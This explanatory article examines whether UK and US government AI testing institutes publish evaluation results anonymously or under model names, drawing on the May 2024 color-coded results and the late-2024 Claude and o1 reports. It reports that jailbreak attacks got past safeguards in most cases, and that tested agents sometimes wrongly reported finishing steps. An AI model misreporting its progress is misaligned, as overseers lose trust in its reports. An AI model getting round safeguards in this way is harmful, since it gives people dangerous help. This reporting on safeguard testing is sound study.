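# Anonymized and attributed publication of government AI test results

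## What do government AI testers do, and who learns the results?

Government AI testers examine the most advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The United Kingdom and the United States each have a public institute for this work. Each institute must decide who sees its results and, if it publishes them, whether to name the company behind the model. In May 2024 the UK institute published results for five models that it identified only by color, but that November and December it joined the US institute in reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both institutes rely on agreements with the companies for early access to new models, so a decision about names may affect what they can test next.

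### The two institutes and their powers

The British institute grew out of an earlier government taskforce, as Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told the chair of a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The Prime Minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023, and the government launched it days later at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 14 February 2025 a later technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), announced that it would become the AI Security Institute, a name he thought better fitted its focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Both names shorten to AISI, so "UK AISI" here refers to the institute under either name. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister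 and the cabinet, as set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* presents that change as a turn away from "safety". By October 2026 the institute had been renamed again, as NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, though the page still lists an assessment from earlier that year under the name CAISI.

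Neither institute licenses models. In its policy of 9 February 2024, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself "a secondary check" and said that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' decisions about releasing the systems it tests. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published in November 2024, the institute wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a particular model as safe. By then, the British government had announced plans to put the institute on a statutory footing but had not yet done so.

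CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, the companies that train models and decide whether to release them. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a wider voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under section 3(c), the scheme creates no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. OpenAI responded by calling for binding national rules and mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

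### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In a simple example from UK AISI's 2024 policy, the institute's researchers tracked a set of language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions, which rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In more elaborate "human uplift" studies, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and the testers measure how much the model helps, roughly as in a clinical trial. Agent evaluations test what a model can do with tools such as a web browser. In one demonstration by the research lab METR, an agent told to steal a student's login details researched its target and drafted the scam email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

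Safeguards are the measures that make a deployed model refuse or block harmful requests, and a safeguard test measures how hard they are to get around. Before the Bletchley summit, UK AISI ran such a test with the company Faculty AI. Basic prompting broke a language model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should block) took a couple of hours, and the institute judged them within reach of relatively low-skilled attackers. In some cases the safeguards never triggered, so the testers didn't have to bypass them. A common measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

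If publicity changes developers' behavior at all, it seems most likely to do so through safeguard results. Safeguards that fail against a basic prompt are a fault that the developer can work on. A high score in microbiology is not obviously a fault, since the same knowledge is useful to students and vaccine researchers, and the developer may well be proud of it.

### Testing with and without the developer's consent

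Government testers, like anyone else, can query a released model. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer lets people download it, they can also run it on their own computers. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026, required only what Z.ai had already made public. UK AISI also regularly evaluates publicly available models. It cannot test them all, and in 2024 it chose which to test by rough signs of risk, such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

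Before a model is released, it is still in the developer's hands, so testers need the developer's consent unless they have the legal power to demand access. They can also need consent after release, because capability testers want a version that does not refuse dangerous questions. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. "Access" therefore includes the unreleased model, the version without safeguards, and technical information that outsiders lack.

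Much government testing now depends on such consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the US institute since 2024, and the May 2026 announcement added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked with it.

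### What UK AISI said it would publish

Under its policy of 9 February 2024, UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information.

The institute keeps some of its methods secret because a developer that knew the 101 microbiology questions could train a model to answer them well or badly, and the score would then mean little. But in November 2024 it released dozens of evaluations for Inspect, its open-source testing platform, so that other researchers could run them.

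Withholding proprietary material protects the developer, whose unreleased product the testers have seen from the inside, and withholding security-sensitive material, such as a working jailbreak or a usable step toward a weapon, protects the public. A developer's name doesn't fit easily into either category. It is hardly a trade secret once the model is on sale, and it gives an attacker little help by itself, although an attacker who sees it next to an unrepaired weakness knows where to look.

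The policy has no rules on whether to name models, when to publish results, or who picks the "select portion". Examples in the same document show that UK AISI was already publishing findings without naming models three months before the color-coded results of May 2024. The microbiology scores are from "a set of LLMs" (large language models), and the safeguards that failed are from an unidentified model. The model in the institute's test of biased career advice is also unnamed. When told that a teenager liked French and history, it recommended diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent.

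### Who may learn a finding

The developer is usually among the first to learn the results. UK AISI gives feedback to the companies it tests but does not guarantee that the feedback is accurate, and NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. Private reporting means giving findings to a developer or another government without publishing them. When it works well, a developer can fix a weakness before outsiders learn of it.

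The testers' own government learns the results next, and informing it is the main reason the institutes exist. UK AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. In the United States, evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where few people could read the results.

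Partner governments may also learn of a finding. UK AISI and US AISI signed an agreement in April 2024 and ran several joint testing exercises over the following months. The AI Security Institute's website still lists "sharing findings with allies" as part of its work.

The public has the weakest claim to test results. UK AISI said in November 2024 that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The American order of June 2026 leans further toward confidentiality. Developers who join the scheme can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order also has agencies measure cyber abilities through a classified process. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalized the framework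 in August 2026 and had still not released it on 10 September.

### Four choices and three forms of publication

Arguments about the openness of testers tend to run together four separate choices:

- whether to publish anything at all
- whether to name the model and its developer
- when to publish: before release, on the day, or after the developer has had time to repair a fault
- how much detail to give about the method and the result

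A tester can combine these choices in almost any way. It can name a company and disclose almost nothing else, for instance by announcing that it tested the company's new model and passed on its findings, or it can publish every score without any names. In the May 2026 announcement, NIST named the developers that had signed agreements and gave the number of evaluations, but did not list the models or give any results. The choices are worth separating because people who object to naming are often objecting to something else. Someone who worries that a report will help attackers is objecting to the amount of detail, or to publication before the flaw is fixed, and leaving out the name may do little to address that.

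There are three ways to handle names when publishing test results. Suppose testers put 100 harmful requests to each of five models, and one company's model answers 60 while the others each answer fewer than 20.

Anonymized publication gives results for each model but replaces the names with labels, as in "Model C complied with 60 requests." Readers learn that one model is far worse than the rest but cannot tell which one to avoid. Attributed publication reports the same result under the name of the model and its developer. Aggregate publication combines the results into a trend or a best score and does not assess individual models. The testers might report, for example, that compliance averaged 25% across the five models. Readers then cannot tell that one model did far worse than the others, and its developer does not have to answer for the result publicly.

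Publications sometimes name some models and leave others anonymous. A summary on UK AISI's website reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as unnamed "frontier closed models" released four to seven months before them.

### The two claims about naming

Supporters of attributed publication claim that naming developers makes them act. But if a developer has already received a finding privately, it learns nothing new about its own model from being named in a public report. Any added effect of naming must come from outsiders, such as customers who choose another product, journalists who ask questions or legislators who call a hearing, or from the developer's wish to avoid those reactions. A repair made after a report named the developer doesn't show that naming caused it, since the developer might have done the same after a private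 message. Testing the claim requires comparing developers that were only told privately with developers that were told privately and then named in public. Where testers worked on a released model without the developer's help, the developer may first learn of the finding from the publication, and could then repair the fault simply because someone had pointed it out.

The argument against naming developers is that testers would lose access. A developer that expects embarrassment can decline the next test, hand over the model later, or withhold the version without safeguards, and neither institute could compel it to cooperate under the voluntary arrangements described above. But a developer cannot withdraw what it has already released to everyone. It may also want to keep cooperating for reasons such as free expert testing and good relations with a government that could one day regulate it.

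Both claims assume that a developer minds being named. If it does not, attributed publication does no harm but also puts no pressure on it. If it minds a great deal, it can respond by fixing the model or by keeping the testers out, and logic alone is not enough to predict which it will do.

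## What could readers learn from the UK's unnamed results of May 2024?

On 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit opened in Seoul, UK AISI (2024) published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, its first technical blog post. It gave results for five large language models from "major labs", all already in public use, under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The post does not say which companies made the models or whether each came from a different company.

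According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same day, the tests ran in April. The institute had also tested a model before its release, and it promised to share more about its pre-release testing "in due course". The color-coded results cover only models that were already publicly available, and the post presents them as a subset of the exercise's findings.

### Chemistry, biology and cyber tests

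The largest test used more than 600 private, expert-written questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and lab automation. Models had to write their answers rather than pick from a list. For comparison, UK AISI also gave questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and took up to an hour on each question.

All five models got some answers right in every area. Red, Purple and Blue did about as well as the experts overall, and Green was slightly weaker. Purple beat the experts on some advanced biology questions that called for experimental ideas. Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts or the other models did, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

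A reader choosing between models might reasonably be cautious about that last result, because it depends on the category where the grading worked least well.

A language model graded the answers, and less than 1% of the time it passed one that human graders had judged wrong. It agreed with them less about what counted as a partial answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.52 between the automated grader and the humans, and 0.8 among the humans. UK AISI later improved the grader, but the published results came from the earlier version. If the post had named the model it called Yellow, the developer could fairly have objected to the grading on technical grounds.

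The institute tested cyber skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a file or on a server. It used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students, and 10 private ones written by its own experts. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of three attempts. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they sometimes worked out what a compiled program did but made no progress on any other type of problem. Scores on the private challenges were similar, which makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorized published solutions.

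### Agent tasks and safeguards

UK AISI tested whether the models Purple, Green and Blue could complete software tasks without human help. The short tasks, such as repairing a fault on a Linux machine, would take an expert engineer less than an hour, while the long ones, such as building a web app, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and Green completed less than 10%. No model finished a long task, though some reached early milestones. The post contradicts itself about Green, stating in one sentence that it attempted both kinds of task and in another that the institute did not assess it on the long ones.

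Weak tools probably don't explain these failures. To check the software that connected the models to their tools, the institute ran it on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. It scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best system then listed. The models made syntax errors on short tasks, and on long ones they planned well but tested their work too little or wrongly reported that they had finished a step.

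The safeguard tests covered Red, Purple, Green and Blue. The testers first asked each model harmful questions directly, some from the public HarmBench collection and some from a private set asking for information with little innocent use. Most models refused most of the time, but Green answered up to 28% of the private questions. The testers then tried to get around the safeguards with fairly basic attacks. When they made five attempts at each question, all four models complied at least once with almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports rates of 90% to 100%.

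UK AISI also checked whether the attacks made answers worse, because a model that complies but gives nonsensical answers is less dangerous. It tested the models on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy. This is indirect evidence that the harmful answers could have been correct too.

Of the two safeguard results, the one from direct questions is better for ranking models. The testers asked every model the same direct questions, so Green's 28% can be fairly compared with the other models' results. But they tuned a different attack for each model, so a small gap between two models under attack might reflect the quality of the attacks instead of the strength of the safeguards.

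Yellow's missing score is easy to overlook. The post's opening summary introduces five models and then says that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable. TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to* applied the finding to all five, while Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* correctly applied it to four. The post doesn't explain the omission, but it does say that the institute concentrated on the most capable models for some problems, which may be why. The missing score isn't evidence that Yellow passed.

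### Which findings needed a name

The finding about attacks is almost as useful without the models' names. A minister deciding whether to rely on developers' safeguards needs to know whether those safeguards hold, and in all four cases they didn't. Since every model in this small group from major labs gave way to basic attacks, similar models probably would too, although UK AISI did not choose the group at random. Names also matter little for the long software tasks. No model succeeded at them, and that result described the state of the technology in April 2024 better than it described any one product.

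The findings about Green and Yellow lose far more from anonymity. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers would want to avoid a model that answers more than a quarter of plainly harmful questions when asked directly. It could learn from the post that such a model was on the market, but not which one. HarmBench is public, so with a name and version number, other researchers could have repeated that part of the safeguard test and perhaps found a mistake. Purple's developer also got no public credit for the model's good score in experimental biology, though such credit may be of limited value to a company that also has to show its product is safe.

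Some of this loss would have remained if UK AISI had listed the five models alphabetically without saying which color stood for which model. Readers would have known that each named model could answer some expert questions in all four areas of chemistry and biology, because all five could. UK AISI tested only four models against attacks and found all four vulnerable, so each named model would have had a four-in-five chance of being one of them. (A separate list of those four would have removed this uncertainty.) But readers still could not have told which model was Green, since each had only a one-in-five chance of being it.

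Listing the five developers without showing which result belonged to which would have put four of them under suspicion for the fifth's result, and customers still would not have known which model to avoid.

Readers actually had less information than this, because they also had to guess which models were in the test. If a reader could think of ten models that fitted the description and had no reason to favor any of them, each would have a one-in-two chance of being in the test and a one-in-ten chance of being Green. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the institute knew whether it had tested the latest versions, and speculation about that began the same day.

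### How the colors could give a model away

UK AISI used the same colors throughout the post, so a reader can collect everything it reports about one model. The written results add up to this:

| Label | Chemistry and biology | Short agent tasks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Similar to experts | No result given | Vulnerable to attack |
| Purple | Similar to experts, better on some questions | 20–40% completed | Vulnerable to attack |
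| Green | Marginally weaker than experts | Under 10% completed | Vulnerable to attack; answered up to 28% of private harmful questions without one |
| Blue | Similar to experts | 20–40% completed | Vulnerable to attack |
| Yellow | More incomplete or partial answers | No result given | Not tested |

The profiles are useful even without the models' names. They show, for instance, that the model most willing to answer harmful questions was also poor at software tasks and slightly behind the experts in science, so although its safeguards were weak, it was somewhat less capable than Purple. Readers could not have connected these results if the institute had reshuffled the colors for each test.

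But readers could also use a model's scores to identify it. The post's charts give each model's scores on the two public sets of cyber challenges and its compliance rates on HarmBench. An outsider could run the same public tests on likely candidates, or look up published scores, and see which candidate's results came closest to those of each color-coded model. UK AISI had made this easier by releasing Inspect, the software it used to run the tests. The April test date also rules out any model released later.

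Five models can be matched to five colors in 120 ways. If a reader identifies one model with certainty, 24 arrangements remain for the other four, and identifying a second leaves six.

Readers would still need some luck to match a label to a model convincingly. Developers update their models, which can change the scores, and results also depend on the tools a model has and the number of attempts it gets. The written results for Red and Blue are similar, so telling them apart would require the finer detail in the charts. The private questions don't help outsiders identify the models, which is useful if the aim is anonymity. A tester could strengthen anonymity by publishing ranges instead of exact scores, or by changing the labels from one test to the next, but readers would then learn less.

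The developers could learn more than other readers, because UK AISI shared detailed findings with each of them about its own model. A company could presumably use those findings to identify its color in the charts and see how it compared with the four other unnamed models, while its customers could not tell which results were its own. Green's developer had what it needed to start on a repair, but outsiders could not ask whether it had done so because they did not know which company it was.

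### The reasons for leaving out the names

The post says only, in parentheses, that "models are anonymised", and gives no reason. The progress report of the same day doesn't give one either. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute had declined to say publicly which models it had tested, again without a reason.

The closest a minister came to explaining the missing names was a month earlier, in an answer about different models. On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired a Commons select committee, asked Michelle Donelan whether the institute had access to new models that developers were about to release. She replied that she could not say which models it was testing because this was "highly commercially sensitive information", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), a copy of the parliamentary record.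 On 9 May another minister, Viscount Camrose, restated the substance of the institute's February policy on publishing results, but his answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), does not mention names.

Later ministers have taken the same position. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, "due to commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He repeated that sentence in March when asked what the department knew about the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026).

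Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the name of an unreleased model, because competitors who learn that the government is testing it may infer that a launch is near. But the five models in the May results had already been released. Publishing a bad score under a developer's name could still have reduced its sales, but sparing a company that embarrassment doesn't protect any secrets.

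Security is a somewhat better argument for withholding the names, at least for Green. But attackers could have found the weak model themselves by asking a few popular chatbots the same question, and they could already learn from the post that one of the models would often answer.

UK AISI may also have doubted that its results were solid enough to attach to a company's name. This is a guess, but several details in the post support it: the trouble with partial answers, the description of the results as a "snapshot", and the plan for an external panel to review future publications. A named ranking that later proved wrong would have been unfair to a developer and embarrassing for an institute less than a year old.

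UK AISI may also have left the models unnamed to protect its access to the developers' next models. It wanted to see those before release, and the press reported that spring that some developers had not provided such access, so it had good reason to avoid giving them an excuse to refuse. Access to the five tested models was not a concern. The public was already using them, and the attacks on their safeguards went through the standard programming interface, so by the post's account the tests needed no special permission.

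## What did the named US–UK reports of late 2024 reveal, and what did they leave out?

Six months after the color-coded results, UK AISI published two technical reports with US AISI that named the models they had tested. The first, published on 19 November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. The second, published on 18 December, covered o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. NIST posted a short summary of each report on its website, and UK AISI posted about each on its own site the same day.

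MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the Claude results as the first the two institutes had shared from parallel pre-release testing. But UK AISI had tested unreleased models before. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's documentation for the original version of the model, released in June 2024. According to that documentation, UK AISI had tested a near-final copy and passed its results to US AISI.

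### From early access to publication

Both exercises followed much the same sequence. The institutes had access to the unreleased model for a limited period, but they do not say how long. Each ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and interpretation. Staff began with a practice set of tasks and read through the results for faults that might be holding the model back. They fixed what they could, then ran the full tests. Without such fixes, a model that failed a task over a formatting error would look less capable than it is. With o1, some problems remained after the full run, so staff made more fixes and ran everything again.

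The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the companies released the models, so the developers could have acted on the findings before any customer used the models. Customers could not read the findings until the institutes published their reports, 28 days after the release of the upgraded Claude and 13 days after the release of o1. Neither report describes any change that a developer made in response.

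### What the models could do

Both reports cover biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development. The institutes tested each new model alongside reference models, which were already on the market. For the upgraded Claude, these were the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they were the same three plus the upgraded Claude. The "best reference" in the table is the highest score among the reference models that the institute ran on that test.

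| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best reference, November | o1 | Best reference, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "non-expert" cyber challenges | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
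| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber tests, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. UK AISI's "non-expert" challenges require the skills of someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, and its "apprentice" challenges require one to three years of professional experience. In the test of improving machine-learning models, a score of 0% means no improvement on the starting version, and 100% generally means matching the best human result.

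Some of the gaps between models are only one challenge. The upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 public challenges (32.5%), and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). US AISI considered this gap smaller than its measurement error. On the apprentice challenges, the upgraded Claude solved five of 14 and its June version solved four.

The 45% for o1 is more notable. The model solved 18 of the 40 public challenges, four more than the best reference model. The error margins of about eight percentage points either way overlap, but all the models attempted the same challenges, so they can reasonably be compared challenge by challenge. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three that none of them did, all in cryptography. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* presented cryptography as the one exception to performance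 otherwise largely on par with the reference models.

On UK AISI's own challenges, o1 did no better than the upgraded Claude and perhaps slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error. The o1 report says in one place that o1 solved 46% of the apprentice challenges, level with Claude, but its detailed results and NIST's summary give 36%. This discrepancy would matter only to specialists if the models were anonymous, but because the report names them, it determines whether OpenAI's new model appears to tie with Anthropic's or trail it.

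UK AISI also gave the upgraded Claude hints, or stepped in when it got stuck, on three challenges that it had failed on its own. It still completed none of them. This is modestly reassuring, because an automated score cannot show how close a model came to succeeding.

US AISI tested biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that PhD-level scientists have also answered. With access to ordinary bioinformatics software, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than the scientists at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, and about as well at reading tables. It did significantly worse at planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting lab protocols and interpreting figures. OpenAI's o1 matched the scientists on tables and approached them on sequences. It matched them on cloning only when US AISI took its most common answer from 20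 attempts.

None of this directly measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In the Claude report, US AISI wrote that it had tested practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, it wrote that it was still uncertain how the model's biological abilities might translate into real-world risks.

### How Claude's safeguards failed

UK AISI took an attack it had developed against the June version of Claude and tried it, unaltered, on the upgraded version. It drew one set of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection it had also used in May. The upgraded model complied with 77.8% of these requests on the first try and with 97.8% at least once within five tries. The rates were somewhat lower, at 71.8% and 85.3%, on a private set about criminal activity that UK AISI had developed in consultation with the Home Office. The attack barely changed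 the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, which was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it.

The same attack had a first-try success rate of 98.7% against the June version on HarmBench, so the upgrade did resist it better. But attacks work best on the model they were tuned for, and US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that a lower rate on the new version may reflect this instead of stronger safeguards. Other attacks gave mixed results. One succeeded more often on the upgraded model than on the old one (35.7% versus 25% on the first try), and another succeeded much less often (19% versus 53% within 20 tries). UK AISI did not tune any attack for the upgraded model, so an attacker who took the time to do so could presumably have succeeded more often.

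US AISI ran its own tests and used a language model to rate how helpful the answers to harmful requests were, from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. On 50 answers that staff had also rated, the rating model gave the same score 32 times and came within one point 47 times. The exact shares are therefore somewhat uncertain, though the large increase is clear.

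UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. Both institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. A hurried reader could easily have missed how bad the numbers were. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives percentages for the cyber and software tests but none for the safeguards, which it says were circumvented "in most cases" and "routinely". The 77.8% figure appears only on page 35 of the technical report. Even so, the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called the biology and safeguard results alarming.

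The report does not show whether a competitor's safeguards would have held up better. The institutes ran these attacks only on the two versions of Claude, although they included OpenAI's models in other parts of the report. A customer choosing between the companies therefore had a bad safeguard result for Anthropic and none for OpenAI.

### Competitors' names and the warnings against ranking

The reports name the reference models, so each company's products also appear in the report on its rival. The report about Anthropic, for example, includes GPT-4o's result on UK AISI's apprentice cyber challenges, where it solved none of the 14. The institutes told Anthropic their initial findings before publication, but do not say whether they also showed OpenAI its models' scores.

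Both reports warn that their comparisons are meant only to help interpret the results and are not a reliable ranking. In November the institutes had tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models, which could make OpenAI's models look worse than they were. This suits a safety test, because it makes the testers less likely to overlook a new danger in the model they are assessing, but it's a poor way to choose a product. The institutes also gave every model a fixed number of attempts, regardless of price, although a customer could buy more attempts from a cheaper model for the same money.

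Combining the two reports can mislead readers even if they don't intend to rank developers. In US AISI's test of improving machine-learning models, the upgraded Claude averaged 57% in November and 49% in December. For the December report, US AISI doubled the number of attempts, changed the limits on messages and time, and averaged the scores over eight tasks instead of nine. Comparing o1's 48% in December with Claude's November score would suggest that OpenAI was well behind, but the two models scored about the same under the December conditions. Claude's score on the apprentice cyber challenges rose between the reports, from 36% to 46%.

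Naming models makes this kind of mistake possible, since nobody can carry a score for an anonymized model such as "Purple" from one document to the next. It also makes results easier to check, and the Claude report gives each model's exact version and its score on each of the 40 public cyber challenges. Outsiders still could not fully repeat US AISI's safeguard test. The institute published the instructions for its automated grader, but the grader was an unreleased version of the upgraded Claude that does not refuse requests.

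### What the institutes left out

UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models, explaining only that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." In May, it had published a comparison of five unnamed models with human experts in chemistry and biology, but it left out its biology results in November, when the model was named.

The institute may have been willing to publish sensitive scores or model names, but not both together. It could also have withheld the results because newer models were more capable, or because its tests were closer to real weapons work than US AISI's public questions were. In either of those cases, it might have withheld them even if it hadn't named the model.

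The o1 report has no section on safeguards. This may be because the institutes tested a version without all the mitigations that OpenAI planned for the public release, so attacks on its safeguards would have tested a product that no customer would use. But the institutes don't give this explanation, and the finished model had been on sale for 13 days when they published the report.

The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. In one group of UK tasks, where tools might be faulty, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 72% for the upgraded Claude. US AISI and UK AISI adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. They made no claims about other versions of o1, so the low score is weak evidence about the version customers could buy.

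The reports left out some information that the testers had. According to NIST, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests of o1. They read records of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might do on real tasks of concern. The report describes this review but doesn't include the experts' opinions. In the Claude report, both institutes also replaced the details of the attacks with labels such as "Known Attack #1". The labels used in May had concealed the developers' names, but this report named the developer and concealed only the details that could help an attacker.

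Neither report gives a verdict on safety. The institutes wrote that readers should not take the results to indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and limited to a few subjects, and noted that an updated version of the model might score differently. The reports also don't set a score at which a model would become worrying. They state that o1 solved 45% of the public cyber challenges, but not whether either institute thought OpenAI should have done anything in response.

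### What the agreements say about publication

The US institute had access to the models through agreements it had announced less than three months before the Claude report. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that these would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

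These terms cover access and feedback. The memoranda themselves do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell:

- whether the institute needs a developer's consent to publish or to use its name
- whether the developer may review a draft and ask for cuts
- how long the institute must wait after a release

The joint report on Claude mentions the institutes' agreements with AI companies once, as the basis for more extensive tests after release, and the joint report on o1 does not discuss them. Neither report describes a review by the developer beyond the sharing of initial findings, and neither explains the terms on which UK AISI got its own access.

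The missing terms affect what the two cases can show. If Anthropic could have blocked the safeguard figures and didn't, at least one developer was willing to tolerate a bad result under its own name. If it had no say, publishing the figures shows only that the institutes were willing to print them. If developers had a veto, the published reports might also be more favorable than the full set, because readers would never see the reports that developers had stopped.

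### Why the comparison with May 2024 is not an experiment

Comparing developers' behavior after the May results with their behavior after the two joint reports would not isolate the effect of publishing names, because much else had also changed.

| | May 2024 | Claude, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | UK AISI | US AISI and UK AISI | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Main subject | Five models under color labels | One named model | One named model |
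| Reference models | None | Three, named | Four, named |
| Status when tested | Already public | Unreleased | Unreleased |
| Publication | The month after the tests | 28 days after release | 13 days after release |
| Chemistry and biology | UK results on private questions | US results on public biology questions | US results on public biology questions |
| Safeguards | Four models | Two versions of Claude | Not covered |

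Any repair Anthropic made soon after November could have been a response to the private findings alone, or to the prospect of further tests by the American government. Attention also fell on a single model, whereas five models had shared it in May.

If the institutes kept receiving new models after December, that would not prove that naming is harmless either, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to testing and may have agreed to publication too. UK AISI withheld the models' names in May, when it attacked their safeguards through an interface open to any customer, but published the name in November, when it needed Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased model. This fits poorly with the theory that testers hide names whenever they depend on a developer's goodwill. An agreement that covered publication would explain the change, but so would a new policy or a preference on the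 American side.

The two exercises are most comparable in their attacks on safeguards. With five tries at each request, UK AISI's attacks got models to comply with almost all requests in May and almost all HarmBench requests in November. Only the November results named the model. The comparison is still inexact, because UK AISI tuned its May attacks to each model but did not tune the November attack to the upgraded Claude.

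## When do government testers name a model, and when do they leave the name out?

In the two years after the two named reports of late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI named some models but continued to anonymize others, either by pooling their results or by replacing their names with labels. Some documents included both named and anonymized models. Three things might explain the difference: whether the finding concerns weak safeguards, whether it ranks rival developers, and whether the testers needed a developer's consent. Each explanation fits some cases but has clear exceptions.

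### Results without names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released on 18 December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute wrote that it wanted to illustrate high-level trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Until then it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and better public understanding as the reasons for publishing.

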